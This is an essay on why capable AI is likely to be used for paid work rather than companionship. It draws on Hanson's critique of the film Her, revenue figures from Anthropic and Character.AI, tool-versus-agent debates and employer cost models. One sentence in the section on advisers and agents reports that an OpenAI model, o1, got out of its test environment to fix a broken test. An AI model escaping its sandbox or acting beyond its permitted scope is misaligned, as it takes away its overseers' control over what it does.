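# Economic incentives for deploying advanced AI systems into paid work

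## What is the argument that capable AI will not remain a companion?

Artificial intelligence that matches human abilities could keep people company, give them advice, or do the jobs that employers now pay people to do. The economist Robin Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, traces economists' interest in the last of these back to 1821, when David Ricardo wrote about how machines that directly replace labour could affect wages. A narrower question is whether capable AI could remain a companion (a product for a continuing personal relationship with its user) or an adviser while people went on doing the paid work.

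Spike Jonze's film *Her* (2013) imagines such a world. Theodore Twombly, a lonely man in near-future Los Angeles, buys an AI operating system, Samantha, and falls in love with it. He writes personal letters for strangers for a living. His company's computers make the letters look handwritten, as The New Atlantis noted in its review.

Hanson reviewed the film too, in *Her Isn't Realistic*, while it was up for several Oscars. He granted that it might accurately show how someone would respond to such an AI, but he objected to the world around the couple. Theodore pays a small sum for a mind far more powerful than most human minds, then mainly chats with it instead of having it do his job. He and his friends go on earning good money at work that no AI takes over, and after a few months the AIs all leave together, leaving no copies. Hanson compared this to a story in which children can buy nuclear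 weapons for a dollar at the drug store, a few of them use the weapons to dig a cave to play in, and then the world misplaces the rest. He thought Steven Spielberg's *A.I. Artificial Intelligence* (2001) did much better, because its machines have great economic value, displace people from jobs, and improve gradually. He found mistakes in that film as well, such as robots that need no power supply, but considered them minor.

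Hanson's objection to *Her* is that if anyone can cheaply buy a mind like Samantha, the economy around the buyers will change. He was not forecasting that human-level AI was close. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he judged that the AI boom then under way looked no different from earlier ones, and that nobody had a good sense of how much research remained.

### Four premises

Hanson did not set the objection out step by step, but it rests on four claims.

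1. The abilities that make an AI a convincing companion also let it do much paid work.
2. It does that work for less than a person's wage.
3. Those who own or rent it gain by using it so.
4. Nobody able to stop them does.

If all four premises hold, capable AI ends up in paid work. AI companions may well continue to exist, since the argument concludes only that capable systems will not be just companions. Whether people lose their jobs or their pay falls depends on further assumptions about wages. The conclusion needs all four premises, and each could turn out false.

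The abilities that make an AI good company overlap with those needed for paid work. In the film *Her*, Samantha picks out the best of Theodore's letters, compiles them into a book and gets a publisher to accept it. An editor and a literary agent would charge for that. The job uses many of the abilities that make her a good companion, including remembering what Theodore has written, judging tone and having some sense of how a stranger will feel on reading it.

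The overlap would fail if a system could charm people without being reliable. *Can AI Tools Be Pro-Worker* (2026) argues that a tool that automates a task has to perform almost flawlessly, and that AI, because it does not follow fixed rules, is less trustworthy on its own than a conventional computer system but more valuable as a collaborator. *A Better Way to Think About AI* (Autor and Manyika, 2025) describes an MIT experiment in which an AI diagnostic tool, CheXpert, did better than two-thirds of the radiologists, yet giving radiologists its predictions did not improve their performance on average. They did not know when to trust it. CheXpert also could not take in the medical histories and conversations that radiologists rely on, so it could not simply replace them.

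That is good evidence against automating a whole job with a tool of that kind. It is weaker evidence against the premise, which is only about *much* paid work. Autor and Manyika's wider doubts also cover a limited period, since in August 2025 they expected AI to fall short of full automation for most of the next decade. According to the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, two questions divide people in the debate over AI and jobs: when AI will complete many work tasks reliably, and how strongly new jobs will appear.

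An AI that can do the work must also cost less than the person. Its cost should be compared with the worker's marginal product, the extra output from one more unit of labour. If a third barista on a Saturday morning lets a café sell $40 more coffee an hour, net of ingredients, the café will pay up to $40 for that hour, and competition between cafés pushes the wage towards that figure. If a machine can add the same sales for $10 an hour, the café will use the machine instead.

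Hanson's growth model gives a formula for when investors will build machines to replace workers. A machine that costs *P* ties up money that could earn interest at a rate *I*, and it loses value as the price of newer machines falls at a rate *d*. Its owner therefore needs it to earn (*I* + *d*)*P* a year. In Hanson's numerical example, prices halve every two years, which makes *d* about 35%. At an interest rate of, say, 5%, a $100,000 machine must earn roughly $40,000 a year. Investors build machine workers only once falling prices bring this threshold below what the person being replaced adds, and they recover their money from the wages the machines earn.

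Using a machine has a price, but it also has an opportunity cost, the value of the best alternative use of a resource. In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, the economics writer Noah Smith gives the example of a venture capitalist who types faster than his secretary but hires the secretary anyway, because time he spent typing would be time away from making deals. Smith then applies the same reasoning to AI. Suppose that a fixed amount of compute, the computing capacity that runs AI systems, produces $1,000 of value in a doctor's appointment or $2,000 in electrical engineering, while a human doctor produces $200 in the same appointment. If the AI does the engineering and the human sees the patient, the total is $2,200. If the AI sees the patient, the total is $1,000 plus whatever the doctor can produce elsewhere. The human therefore keeps the appointment, despite being a fifth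 as productive at it, unless the doctor could produce more than $1,200 in other work.

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) makes a similar distinction for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all economically valuable work given enough compute. AGI would make it feasible to automate every task, but some tasks might still not be worth the compute.

Scarce compute can therefore make the cost premise false for many jobs, perhaps for a long time, but it doesn't make the film's scenario plausible. The AI in Smith's example already has a job as an engineer, and every hour it spent chatting with Theodore would mean losing $2,000 worth of engineering. If compute is scarce, a companion as able as Samantha is expensive, and employers will outbid a man who pays a small sum for one. If compute is plentiful, he can have both his conversation and an AI worker. Samantha is holding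 8,316 other conversations while talking to him, and Khoo (2024), in *Five Things the Movie Her Got Wrong, and a Bit Right*, wonders whether a shortage of compute explains why the number is not higher.

The third premise concerns who gains, which depends on how people use the AI. Autor and Manyika illustrate substitution with a dishwasher, which does its job without the person who used to stand at the sink, and complementarity with a stethoscope, which makes a doctor better at the job but doesn't help a layperson. A related distinction separates tool AI, which advises or assists while a person decides and acts, from an agent, which carries out a task over many steps without a person approving each one. Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* illustrates this with Google Maps and the self-driving car. Good directions are useful, but the traveller would rather arrive without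 having to drive.

Branwen also argues from speed, using Amdahl's law. If a person's part in a process takes up a fraction *h* of the total time, then making everything else instantaneous speeds the process up by a factor of at most 1/*h*. A trading firm whose human overseers account for half the delay in each decision can at most double its speed, however good its software gets. *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) makes a similar point about scale. A vacuum cleaner needs a person in the room, whereas a thousand robots could clean a thousand rooms with nobody there.

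The gain disappears where mistakes cost more than the wages saved, or where buyers want a person. In Hanson's model, human wages can keep rising with the economy if people place a special value on services that only humans can provide. The gain can also be absent because nobody is there to collect it, which is roughly the situation in *Her*. Samantha keeps running when Theodore turns the sound off, she forms other relationships without asking him, and nobody pays a subscription fee. Khoo calls the absence of money and corporate interests the film's most important departure from reality. An owner would have a reason to ask whether Samantha could earn more in other work than as a companion.

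*Why I’m worried about job loss* describes firms as cost-minimisers that will use whatever combination of inputs gives the most output per dollar, "barring policy". The fourth premise is that neither policy nor private decisions will prevent this.

### Who could keep AI out of paid work

Confinement is any rule or choice that keeps a capable AI system in a few permitted roles and out of most paid work. For example, a school confines a chatbot on a small scale when it lets pupils discuss a poem with it but has teachers mark all the essays. The system need not be physically isolated. Developers, customers and lawmakers can all impose confinement, and it matters a good deal which of them does.

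A developer can sell its system only as a companion, or withhold the ability to act. Luke Drago's *Technocalvinism*, a reply to Barnett and colleagues, argues that developers' choices matter because few people can push the frontier of AI forward, and those few could agree to build systems that help a person complete a task rather than systems that replace the person. Drago adds that workers who fear replacement will pay for tools that keep them competitive, which would give such developers a market. If that market is big enough, it also weakens the third premise, since owners would gain more from assisting people than from replacing them. But Drago concedes that the incentive is stronger while ordinary people still have money to spend. One developer's restraint also doesn't prevent a rival from selling a comparable model to employers.

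Theodore is an example of confinement by the customer. Nothing in the film stops him from having Samantha write his letters, yet he never does. One man might well choose this, but the film's economy is only plausible if nearly everyone does, including Theodore's employer, which could buy the same system and replace him. Branwen expects people's preferences to differ enough that some will inevitably choose agents. Confinement by the customer seems to me by far the weakest form, because it requires so many people to separately turn down the same gain.

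 Employers in particular would be turning it down in front of competitors who might not.

Laws can bind both developers and customers, at least within a country's borders. A statute could reserve diagnosis or teaching for licensed people, however capable the machines are. Barnett and colleagues accept that governments have restrained nuclear power and human cloning, but they think neither precedent applies to AI, because nuclear power has substitutes that work about as well and cloning would take decades to give anyone an advantage, whereas AI that does paid work promises large gains quickly. Smith prefers some limit on data centres, which would cap the amount of AI but leave its roles to the market, so the AI in his example would still do engineering. RAND, a research organisation, has modelled a "Tool World" in which AI stays strictly assistive, and its analysts point to substantial economic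 incentives against keeping AI in that role.

### Predicting it and approving of it

Barnett and colleagues argue that full automation is inevitable because AI systems that replace workers will outcompete those that assist them. They argue separately that it is desirable because it would bring material abundance and medical cures. A reader can accept either argument without the other.

Barnett and colleagues have a stake in both answers. *A tech founder is getting skewered online* (Dyos, 2025) reports that their company, Mechanize, aims at the "full automation of all work", and their essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply. Drago, whose own company, Workshop Labs, builds AI for individual users, calls this a contradiction, because people who truly thought the outcome inevitable would not need to recruit for it. That does not quite follow, since someone can believe that a thing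 will happen anyway and still want it sooner, as Barnett and colleagues profess to. Drago's argument about responsibility is stronger, because people are still responsible for what they build even when an incentive explains why they built it.

The fourth premise does connect the two questions. Whether anyone stops AI from moving into paid work depends partly on whether people think it should move there and whether they believe it can be stopped. An essay that persuades engineers and legislators that resisting is pointless therefore makes its own prediction slightly more likely to come true.

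People can also plan for this outcome without deciding whether it will happen. In *Robots-Took-Most-Jobs Insurance*, Hanson proposes splitting a diversified fund of stocks, bonds and real estate into two claims. One pays out if, for example, labour force participation drops from above 35% to below 10% in under ten years, and the other pays out if it does not. Workers buy the first claim and investors buy the second. If machines take most jobs, the workers own the fund and can sell it off to cover living expenses.

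## Why do developers steer their systems towards work?

The developer of a capable AI model can sell it for companionship or for work. Two filings from October 2026 show how differently these markets can pay. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, applied to list its shares and had to publish its accounts. Character Technologies, whose Character.AI app lets people chat with AI characters, went bankrupt, and its chief executive described its finances to the court under oath.

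### What work and companionship earn

Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026), a report for Fortune. An S-1 is the document a company files with US regulators before it sells shares to the public.

Usage-based sales made up 80% of Anthropic's first-half revenue, according to Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*. This only approximates the share from businesses, because individuals can pay by usage and small firms can take out flat subscriptions. But the size of the accounts suggests that most of the money is for work, since hardly anybody spends $100,000 a year on conversation. More than 11,900 organisations and "prosumers" (roughly, individuals who use a product professionally) each spent at least that much in the year to September,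 according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue*. Franzen counts more than 1,900 customers above $1 million, including about 250 above $10 million. If each customer had spent only the minimum for its bracket, together they would have paid about $5.2 billion.

Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which lets a US company keep operating under court supervision, on 12 October. It blamed legal, regulatory and operational troubles, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. The app had about 12 million monthly users, and active users spent an average of two hours a day on it, according to the chief executive's sworn declaration, quoted in Rijo's *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales* (2026). In August it earned $5.3 million, $2.8 million from subscriptions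 and $2.5 million from advertising, while the company lost $8–9 million a month. Rijo puts compute at 45% of its costs. PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026) reports a compute bill of $56.1 million from January to August, or about $7 million a month.

Anthropic's revenue averaged $2.7 billion a month in the first half of the year, roughly 500 times what Character.AI earned in August. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) puts Anthropic's revenue for the quarter that includes August at $16.8 billion. That averages $5.6 billion a month, more than 1,000 times Character.AI's August revenue.

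These ratios mostly reflect the size of the two companies. A developer deciding how to use its chips would rather know what each use earns per dollar of compute.

| | Anthropic, January–June 2026 | Character.AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue per month | $2.7 billion | $5.3 million (August) |
| Compute cost per month | $1.5 billion | $7.0 million (January–August average) |
| Revenue per dollar of compute | $1.82 | $0.76 |
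| Operating loss per month | $0.12 billion | $8–9 million |

On this measure the gap is a little over two to one, far smaller than the gap in revenue, but one company's revenue covers its compute costs and the other's does not. The comparison probably makes Character.AI look better than it should, because August was its best month for revenue and it had stopped developing its own base models, whereas Anthropic's compute bill presumably includes training new ones.

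Still, these two firms don't represent their whole markets. Anthropic is among the most successful sellers of AI for work, so it isn't a typical one. Character.AI also had problems that another companion app might avoid. Families sued it, claiming that their teenage children had killed or harmed themselves after using the app, and in October 2025 it began to shut users under 18 out of open-ended chats. Its founders and technical leaders had already left, according to PYMNTS's *Character.AI Explores Sale or New Funding Amid Rising Costs*. People also confide in general-purpose chatbots such as Claude, and nobody counts the revenue from that use as companion revenue.

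The lawsuits were only part of the reason Character.AI failed. *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reports that the company considered its business unsustainable even without the legal costs. *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) puts salaries and benefits at $19.7 million from January to August. Together with compute, that averaged about $9.5 million a month, well above the company's highest monthly revenue.

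According to Koebler, most AI companies face costs like these, and the larger ones survive because they can keep raising money or can subsidise AI with advertising revenue. Anthropic has raised $141 billion by Mowshowitz's count, but it still has $131 billion of that on hand. Franzen reports that its operations brought in $3.9 billion more cash than they used in the first half of 2026, partly because of the timing of customer payments and bills. So far, customers have therefore covered most of the running costs. It is much less certain that they will also cover the computing Anthropic has promised to buy in later years.

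Companion apps earned $150 million on mobile devices in the first quarter of 2026, according to PYMNTS, more than twelve times as much as in the same quarter of 2023. That is about $50 million a month for the whole group, while one seller of AI for work was averaging more than fifty times as much. The mobile figure excludes web sales, but those would have to be many times larger than mobile sales to close the gap.

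### Why two hours a day brings in so little

Two hours a day is more time than most people spend on any app. If all 12 million monthly users spent that long on Character.AI every day in August, they used it for about 740 million hours, and the company earned less than one cent an hour. But the two-hour average may cover only the people who open the app on a given day. If a quarter of the monthly users did so each day, the company earned about three cents an hour.

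Hours of use show how much people like a product when an extra hour is free, but the amount they will pay depends on their income and what else they could do with their time. Companion users pay from their own income for something that earns them no money, and many of Character.AI's users were young. An employer pays for work out of the revenue it brings in. Replacing an hour of work in a job that pays $20 an hour can be worth up to $20 to the employer, several hundred times what Character.AI collected per hour of use.

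Most of the company's users paid nothing. In 2025 it charged $9.99 a month for extras such as voice calls with the characters. At that price, $2.8 million of subscriptions would come from about 280,000 people, or 2% of monthly users. Advertising brought in about 20 cents a month for each of the other users.

How a developer charges also matters. Under a flat subscription, a user who talks for five hours a day pays the same as one who talks for ten minutes but costs far more to serve, because every reply uses compute. Under usage-based pricing, a customer who doubles its use roughly doubles its bill. Heavy use therefore benefits Anthropic but can hurt a companion app. Charging for companionship by the minute would solve this in theory, but people would probably talk less, and a companion billed by the minute is a rather different product.

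Revenue can rise while use falls. Character.AI had 20 million monthly users in February 2025 and was earning about $2.5 million a month later that year. By August 2026 it had 12 million users but had doubled its revenue by pushing subscriptions and adding advertisements.

People do pay for affection in some forms, but that revenue can fall quickly. Constantin (2026), in *A game deleted a character in 8 days. Revenue fell 74%*, reports that the romance game *Love and Deepspace* earned $38 million in a month, seven times Character.AI's best month. Its writers prepare the storylines in advance, so it falls outside the definition of a companion used here, and its makers do not have to pay for new compute each time a character speaks. After the publisher, Infold, cancelled a character, revenue fell to $10 million in a single month.

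Some companion apps operate more cheaply. Sacra's *Character.AI unit economics mismatch* puts the revenue of Chai, a rival app, at about $40 million a year from more than 10 million users, and attributes its low compute costs to its use of smaller models. Chai therefore earns at most $4 a user a year, less than the roughly $5.30 Character.AI was earning at its August rate, so any advantage Chai has must come from lower costs. Replika, a smaller app that relies more on subscriptions, earns more from each user.

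Character.AI also tried to cut its costs. According to Bot Mutiny, its compute bill fell from $13.8 million a month in 2024 to $10 million in 2025 and $7 million in 2026, partly because it rented cheaper chips and replaced its own models with adapted open-weight ones, which anyone can download. It ran out of money before its revenue covered its costs, though a buyer may still get the app to that point. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company, which investors had valued at $1 billion in 2023, named a bidder that will pay more than $32 million for the app and keep it running if the court approves the sale at a hearing on 7 and 8 December.

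When compute is scarce, a companion service has to earn more to be worth offering. Suppose a developer has chips that cost $1 million a month to run, and the revenue ratios in the table apply. The chips would bring in $1.82 million from work or $760,000 from companionship. If the developer can rent as many more chips as it likes, a companion service is worth offering as soon as it earns more than $1 million. If no more chips are available, every chip used for companionship is taken from paid work, so the service has to earn more than $1.82 million to cover the opportunity cost.

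Such shortages do occur. Franzen reports that Anthropic disclosed it had at times wanted more computing capacity than cloud providers would supply. The earlier example is simplified, because its ratios are averages and demand varies over the day. Chips that office workers leave idle at night could run AI companions for little more than the price of electricity.

A developer can also work around the shortage by running companions on a smaller or cheaper model, as Chai and Character.AI have done. This keeps companionship affordable, but the companion apps that last may be using models far weaker than the best available.

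Anthropic's financial commitments also give it a reason to steer its systems towards work. Franzen describes a single equipment lease that will cost the company about $125 billion over five years, or roughly $2 billion a month, while much of its revenue comes from customers who have made no long-term commitment to stay. The combined mobile revenue of all companion apps would cover less than 3% of that lease. A developer with such a lease needs customers who pay as much as employers do.

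### From adviser to agent

A developer that sells AI for work still has to choose how much of the work the AI does. It could sell only tool AI, with a person approving every step. Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that these systems will lose out to agents, because human approval is slow and expensive and because systems that can act also learn better.

Suppose an insurance claim takes a clerk 100 minutes, 90 to prepare the decision and 10 to approve it. An AI that prepares decisions ten times as fast cuts the total to 19 minutes, and one that is a hundred times as fast cuts it to just under 11. The approval still takes 10 minutes however good the AI gets, so Amdahl's law limits the overall speedup to ten times.

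The incentive to remove the approver grows as the AI improves. At first, skipping approval would have saved 10% of the time. Once the AI is a hundred times as fast as the clerk, skipping approval would save more than 90%. It would also save most of the money. If the clerk earns $30 an hour, ten minutes of approval costs $5, and if the AI's part costs 50 cents, the clerk accounts for about nine-tenths of the expense. At that point an employer might accept somewhat more mistakes than the clerk would have let through.

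Requiring a clerk's approval limits how fast each claim can be processed, but an insurer can hire more clerks to handle more claims at the same time. Extra staff would not help a trading firm, which loses money whenever a decision arrives late, but an insurer may not mind a ten-minute wait. The insurer's main reason to automate approval is to save on clerks' wages, which could be small compared with the cost of a few bad payouts.

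Approval is also less useful if the approver can no longer judge the AI's work. Branwen's example is "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of a chess program. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By about 2007, human errors increasingly decided games, some as trivial as a misplaced click, and people now contribute mainly by preparing the openings. Chess players find out quickly who won, but an insurer may take years to learn that it has been refusing valid claims. Until then, it cannot easily tell whether its clerks are improving the AI's decisions.

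In a filing reported by Franzen, Anthropic says it aims to have millions of copies of Claude working at once on assignments that last for weeks. It also warns that human reviewers may be unable to keep up with such systems, and that it is unclear when an agent's actions legally bind the organisation using it. A customer could respond by no longer reviewing every step, on the grounds that the review will fail anyway, or by refusing to let agents handle contracts and payments at all. Branwen accepts that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow the move to agents, but expects the pressure to continue.

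Branwen's argument about learning begins with the benefit of choosing one's own examples. Suppose the answer to some question changes from no to yes at a hidden point on a line. A system that receives examples from random places on the line needs on the order of 100 of them to locate the point to within 1% of the line's length. A system that can choose its examples starts in the middle, discards the half that cannot contain the point, and repeats, which takes about seven examples. Few real problems are this neat, but the benefit extends well beyond this case.

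Some skills are nearly impossible to learn without acting. Random movements by a robot arm would include almost no successful grips, so a system that only studied recordings of them would have almost nothing to imitate. The system has to try a movement, see how close it came and try a better one. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, first learned to predict the moves of human players. It became superhuman after it played against itself and could explore positions that no person had recorded.

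This is good evidence that developers will train systems by letting them act, but weaker evidence that customers will let them act unsupervised. AlphaGo's developer could have trained it on millions of games against itself and then sold it as an adviser that suggests moves to a person. The learning argument applies to customers mainly when the useful lessons come from their own business, for instance from which of the system's sales emails got a reply. An adviser can also learn from those replies if somebody sends the emails and records the results, but more slowly.

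Stuart Armstrong offers a variant in *Tools want to become agents*. When someone asks a tool AI for the best plan to reach a goal with the resources available, the AI is itself one of those resources. It may well be the most effective one, so the best plan will often give it a large part in carrying out the work. If a shopkeeper asks how to speed up deliveries, the best answer may be to let the AI dispatch the drivers.

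Despite the title, this doesn't require the AI to have ambition. The shopkeeper still has to accept the plan and can ask for one that leaves the system out, but that plan will usually be slower or more expensive, and a competitor may choose the better one. Armstrong's argument therefore shows how a tool AI that works exactly as intended can keep giving its owner reasons to use an agent.

The computer scientist Boaz Barak has replied to Branwen that tools and agents specialise more than they compete. He argues that most of a system's intelligence comes from training a very large model to predict fixed data, which turns compute into ability very efficiently. In his view, agents are useful but will rely on such a model for difficult thinking. Branwen's essay also cites Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), which argues that tool AI for narrow domains will win economically despite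 the advantages of agents.

Barak may be right about where the intelligence comes from, but that does little to keep AI in an advisory role. If a large predictive model can supply an agent's intelligence, a developer that has built one as a tool has already paid for the most expensive part of the agent. Barak also grants that agents are useful, that people will build them, and that restricting AI to tools might sacrifice some of the economic benefit. Drexler's position is the bigger challenge to Branwen, because employers would have no reason to buy agents if narrow tools did the work more cheaply.

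Developers may also have less choice than this debate assumes. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website If Anyone Builds It, agrees that companies build agents because customers want them and it makes business sense. It adds that training an AI to be more effective tends to make it behave more like an agent, whatever its makers intended. One of its examples is o1, an OpenAI model that got out of its test environment to fix a broken test. A single incident cannot establish a tendency, but it suggests that whether a system is a tool depends partly on how it behaves, which a developer cannot guarantee by choosing what to sell.

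### What it would cost to fall behind

A developer could forgo some of this money if its competitors did the same. Anthropic does not appear to think it could do so alone. In Mowshowitz's reading of the S-1, Anthropic's business plan centers on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this. AI research is itself highly paid work, and a developer that uses its own systems for it is also an employer. Confinement would keep those systems from doing the work the developer most wants done.

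That is Mowshowitz's summary, and a company's statements in such a document also deserve some skepticism. Lawyers encourage companies to list everything that might go wrong so that shareholders cannot later complain that they weren't warned. Companies can also use a plan to build AI that improves itself to persuade investors that the shares will be worth far more one day.

Anthropic's results give some independent support. Mowshowitz puts its third-quarter growth at 45%. The revenue figures imply that the second quarter brought in about two and a half times as much as the first, so growth had slowed sharply. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown to a period when Anthropic's models compared less well with those of OpenAI and others, although some people blame a seasonal dip in use. If Mowshowitz is right, a few months of weaker models were enough to send business elsewhere. Customers who pay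 by usage can switch part of their work to a rival without waiting for a contract to end, while Anthropic still owes rent for its computers.

The pressure to steer systems towards work comes less from shareholders than one might expect. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' financial interests with the interests of the people it affects and its stated purpose of developing AI for humanity's long-term benefit. The founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust whose members have no financial stake will elect most of the board. Outside investors could not easily force such a company to take every profitable contract. Even so, Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic will accept outside evaluators unilaterally but will slow its development only if the rest of the industry does too.

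## When does it pay an employer to use AI in place of a person?

An employer choosing between a person and an AI system is comparing what each costs to produce a usable result. The person's cost is mostly wages. The AI's cost includes the compute for each attempt, the time somebody spends checking it, and the cost of failed attempts.

### The cost of an accepted result

Suppose one attempt costs *a*, checking it costs *v*, and the attempt succeeds with probability *p*. An employer that discards failures and tries again needs 1/*p* attempts on average, so each accepted result costs (*a* + *v*)/*p* on average.

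Suppose a task would take a person four hours at $60 an hour, or $240. Each AI attempt costs $5, plus $30 for a colleague on the same wage to spend half an hour checking it. If half the attempts succeed, an accepted result costs an average of $35/0.5 = $70. The AI is cheaper as long as its success rate is above 35/240, or about 15%, so even a system that fails five times out of six can be worth using.

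Checking makes up $60 of the $70 cost of each accepted result. Free compute would therefore save the employer only $10 per result, while halving the checking time would save $30. People still do an average of one hour of work per accepted result, down from four, because each one takes two checks on average.

The formula treats repeated attempts as independent, but an AI that fails at a task once will often fail at it again. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, gives an example in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. An agent running GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites a finding that 83% of METR's sets of repeated runs either all succeeded or all failed, compared with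 about 60% if the runs had been independent.

An employer may therefore prefer to let the AI try once and give the tasks it fails to a person. In the example, that costs $35 plus half of the $240 wage, or $155 on average, so the employer saves $85 a task instead of $170. The break-even success rate is still about 15%, because each $35 attempt has to save at least $35 in wages on average.

Some errors also get past the checker. Suppose that 2% of the AI's accepted results contain a mistake that nobody notices until it has cost the firm $10,000. This raises the average cost of a result from $70 to $270. The person, at $240, is now cheaper if they never make such a mistake. But if 1% of their results contain one, the person costs $340 and the AI is cheaper again. The choice depends on the gap between the two error rates, and in this example the AI is cheaper as long as its rate is less than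 1.7 percentage points above the person's.

More careful checking might be worth its cost. If a full hour of checking cut the AI's unnoticed mistakes to 0.5%, an accepted result would cost $130 and the mistakes would add $50. At a total of $180, the AI would be cheaper than even a person who made no mistakes.

Using AI is therefore more likely to pay when the work is cheap to check. Software often comes with automatic tests that catch faults in seconds, but a second lawyer may need almost as long to check a legal opinion as the first would have needed to write it. If a check costs $235 or more, the AI isn't worth using even if it always succeeds.

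### Reorganising the work

An employer also has a one-time setup cost before the AI can do anything useful. The employer has to connect the system to its records, train staff to check the output, and decide who is responsible when something goes wrong. METR notes that most real work draws on earlier conversations, tacit knowledge or familiarity with existing code, which its own test tasks leave out. A new employee picks these up from colleagues over several months, but somebody may have to write them down for an AI.

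If reorganising costs $500,000 and the AI then saves $170 a task, the firm needs about 2,900 tasks to break even. A firm with 10,000 such tasks a year breaks even in under four months, but one with 100 a year would need 29 years. Large firms therefore have reason to automate sooner, as do firms whose tasks are similar enough to share one setup. Software vendors can reduce small firms' disadvantage by doing the integration once and selling it to thousands of them, as long as those firms work in similar ways.

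Computer vision is a useful precedent because much of the work that machines could do was not worth giving to them. *Beyond AI Exposure* (Svanberg and colleagues, 2024) studied tasks that computer-vision systems could already do. *Discussion* (Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian, 2025), a comment on Restrepo's paper about AGI, reports the study's estimate that employing people would remain cost-effective for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year. Thompson worked on both the study and the comment.

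If the cost of automating a task halved every year for twenty years, it would fall to about a millionth of its starting level, so the tasks people still did by then would have to take up very little paid time at any one firm. If a shop assistant on $20 an hour spends a minute a day looking for gaps on the shelves, the task costs the shop roughly $100 a year. That saving is too small to pay for cameras, a trained model and someone to maintain both.

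Compute costs, at least, have since fallen faster than in that scenario. Thompson and colleagues report that better algorithms between 2014 and 2023 had the same effect as a 22,000-fold increase in the compute used to train language models, and that more efficient hardware contributed a further 45-fold. Together they cut the cost of reaching a given level of performance by roughly 78% a year. Unlike the older vision systems, one language model can serve customers in many trades, so a small firm can rent it instead of paying to train its own.

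But these figures describe training, not the cost of getting a system to work in a particular office, and the wages of the people who check its output do not fall as quickly. Thompson and colleagues also doubt that hardware will keep improving as fast as it once did. Annual growth in microprocessor performance per dollar fell from 48% in 1994–2004 to 8% in 2008–2013. They wrote in October 2025 that many tasks would still cost orders of magnitude more with AI than with people.

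An employer can end up spending more on AI even as prices fall, because it finds more work for the AI to do. According to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), the heaviest users of coding agents at OpenAI run up compute costs of as much as $23,000 a day. At $60 an hour, the same money would buy 383 hours of human work. That spending makes sense only if one researcher's agents do as much work in a day as dozens of people, or do things that no number of people could do in a day.

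### Why longer tasks cost more

So far *p* has been a fixed number, but AI systems succeed less often at longer tasks. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a very simple explanation for this pattern in METR's data. The AI has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, counting the minutes a person would need to do it. It then has a half-life, like a radioactive atom. If *T* is the length of task at which the AI succeeds half the time, its success rate on a task of length *t* is

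*p* = 0.5^(*t*/*T*).

Doubling the length of a task squares an AI's success rate. An AI with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

The cost of using a person rises in proportion to the length of the task, but the cost of using an AI rises exponentially, because each extra hour makes an attempt more expensive and more likely to fail. In the earlier example, compute and checking cost $8.75 per hour of the task. If that rate holds for tasks of every length and *T* is four hours, the AI is cheaper than a $60-an-hour person on tasks of up to about 11 hours. Halving the AI's costs would raise this limit to 15 hours, and doubling *T* would raise it to 22, so for long tasks the employer gains more from a more reliable AI than from a cheaper one.

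Ord has since changed his mind about the constant rate. In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted an analysis by Gus Hamilton that used the Weibull distribution, which allows the risk of failure to change during a task. The success rate becomes

*p* = 0.5^((*t*/*T*)^*k*).

If *k* is 1, the failure rate is constant, as before. If *k* is below 1, the AI becomes less likely to fail the further it gets into a task. Hamilton's estimates for AI agents cluster around 0.6, and his estimate for humans is about 0.37. The AI's cost still rises faster than the person's, but much more slowly than before. The break-even length in the example doubles from 11 hours to 22.

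| Task length | Person | AI, constant risk (*k* = 1) | AI, declining risk (*k* = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | $60 | $10 | $12 |
| 4 hours | $240 | $70 | $70 |
| 8 hours | $480 | $280 | $200 |
| 16 hours | $960 | $2,240 | $690 |
| 40 hours | $2,400 | $358,400 | $5,500 |

An employer would hand the task to a person or divide it up long before paying $358,400 for a week's work. If the risk of failure is constant and someone can check the work every four hours and restart from the last good version, the 40-hour task becomes ten tasks at $70 each, for a total of $700. The cost rises so steeply only when nobody can tell whether the work is going well until it is finished. Employers therefore have a reason to keep a person checking the work at intervals, even when they don't want that person to do any of it.

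It is also unclear whether the risk declines within a task. Zhao shows that the same curve can arise from a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant risk. Suppose half of an AI's tasks are easy and half are hard, and it has a 90% chance of getting through each hour of an easy task and a 50% chance for a hard one. It gets through the first hour of 70% of all tasks. Most of the tasks still going are easy, so it gets through the second hour of 76% of them, and the third hour of 81% of those that remain. The overall failure rate falls each hour because more of the hard tasks have already failed, even though the risk within each task stays constant.

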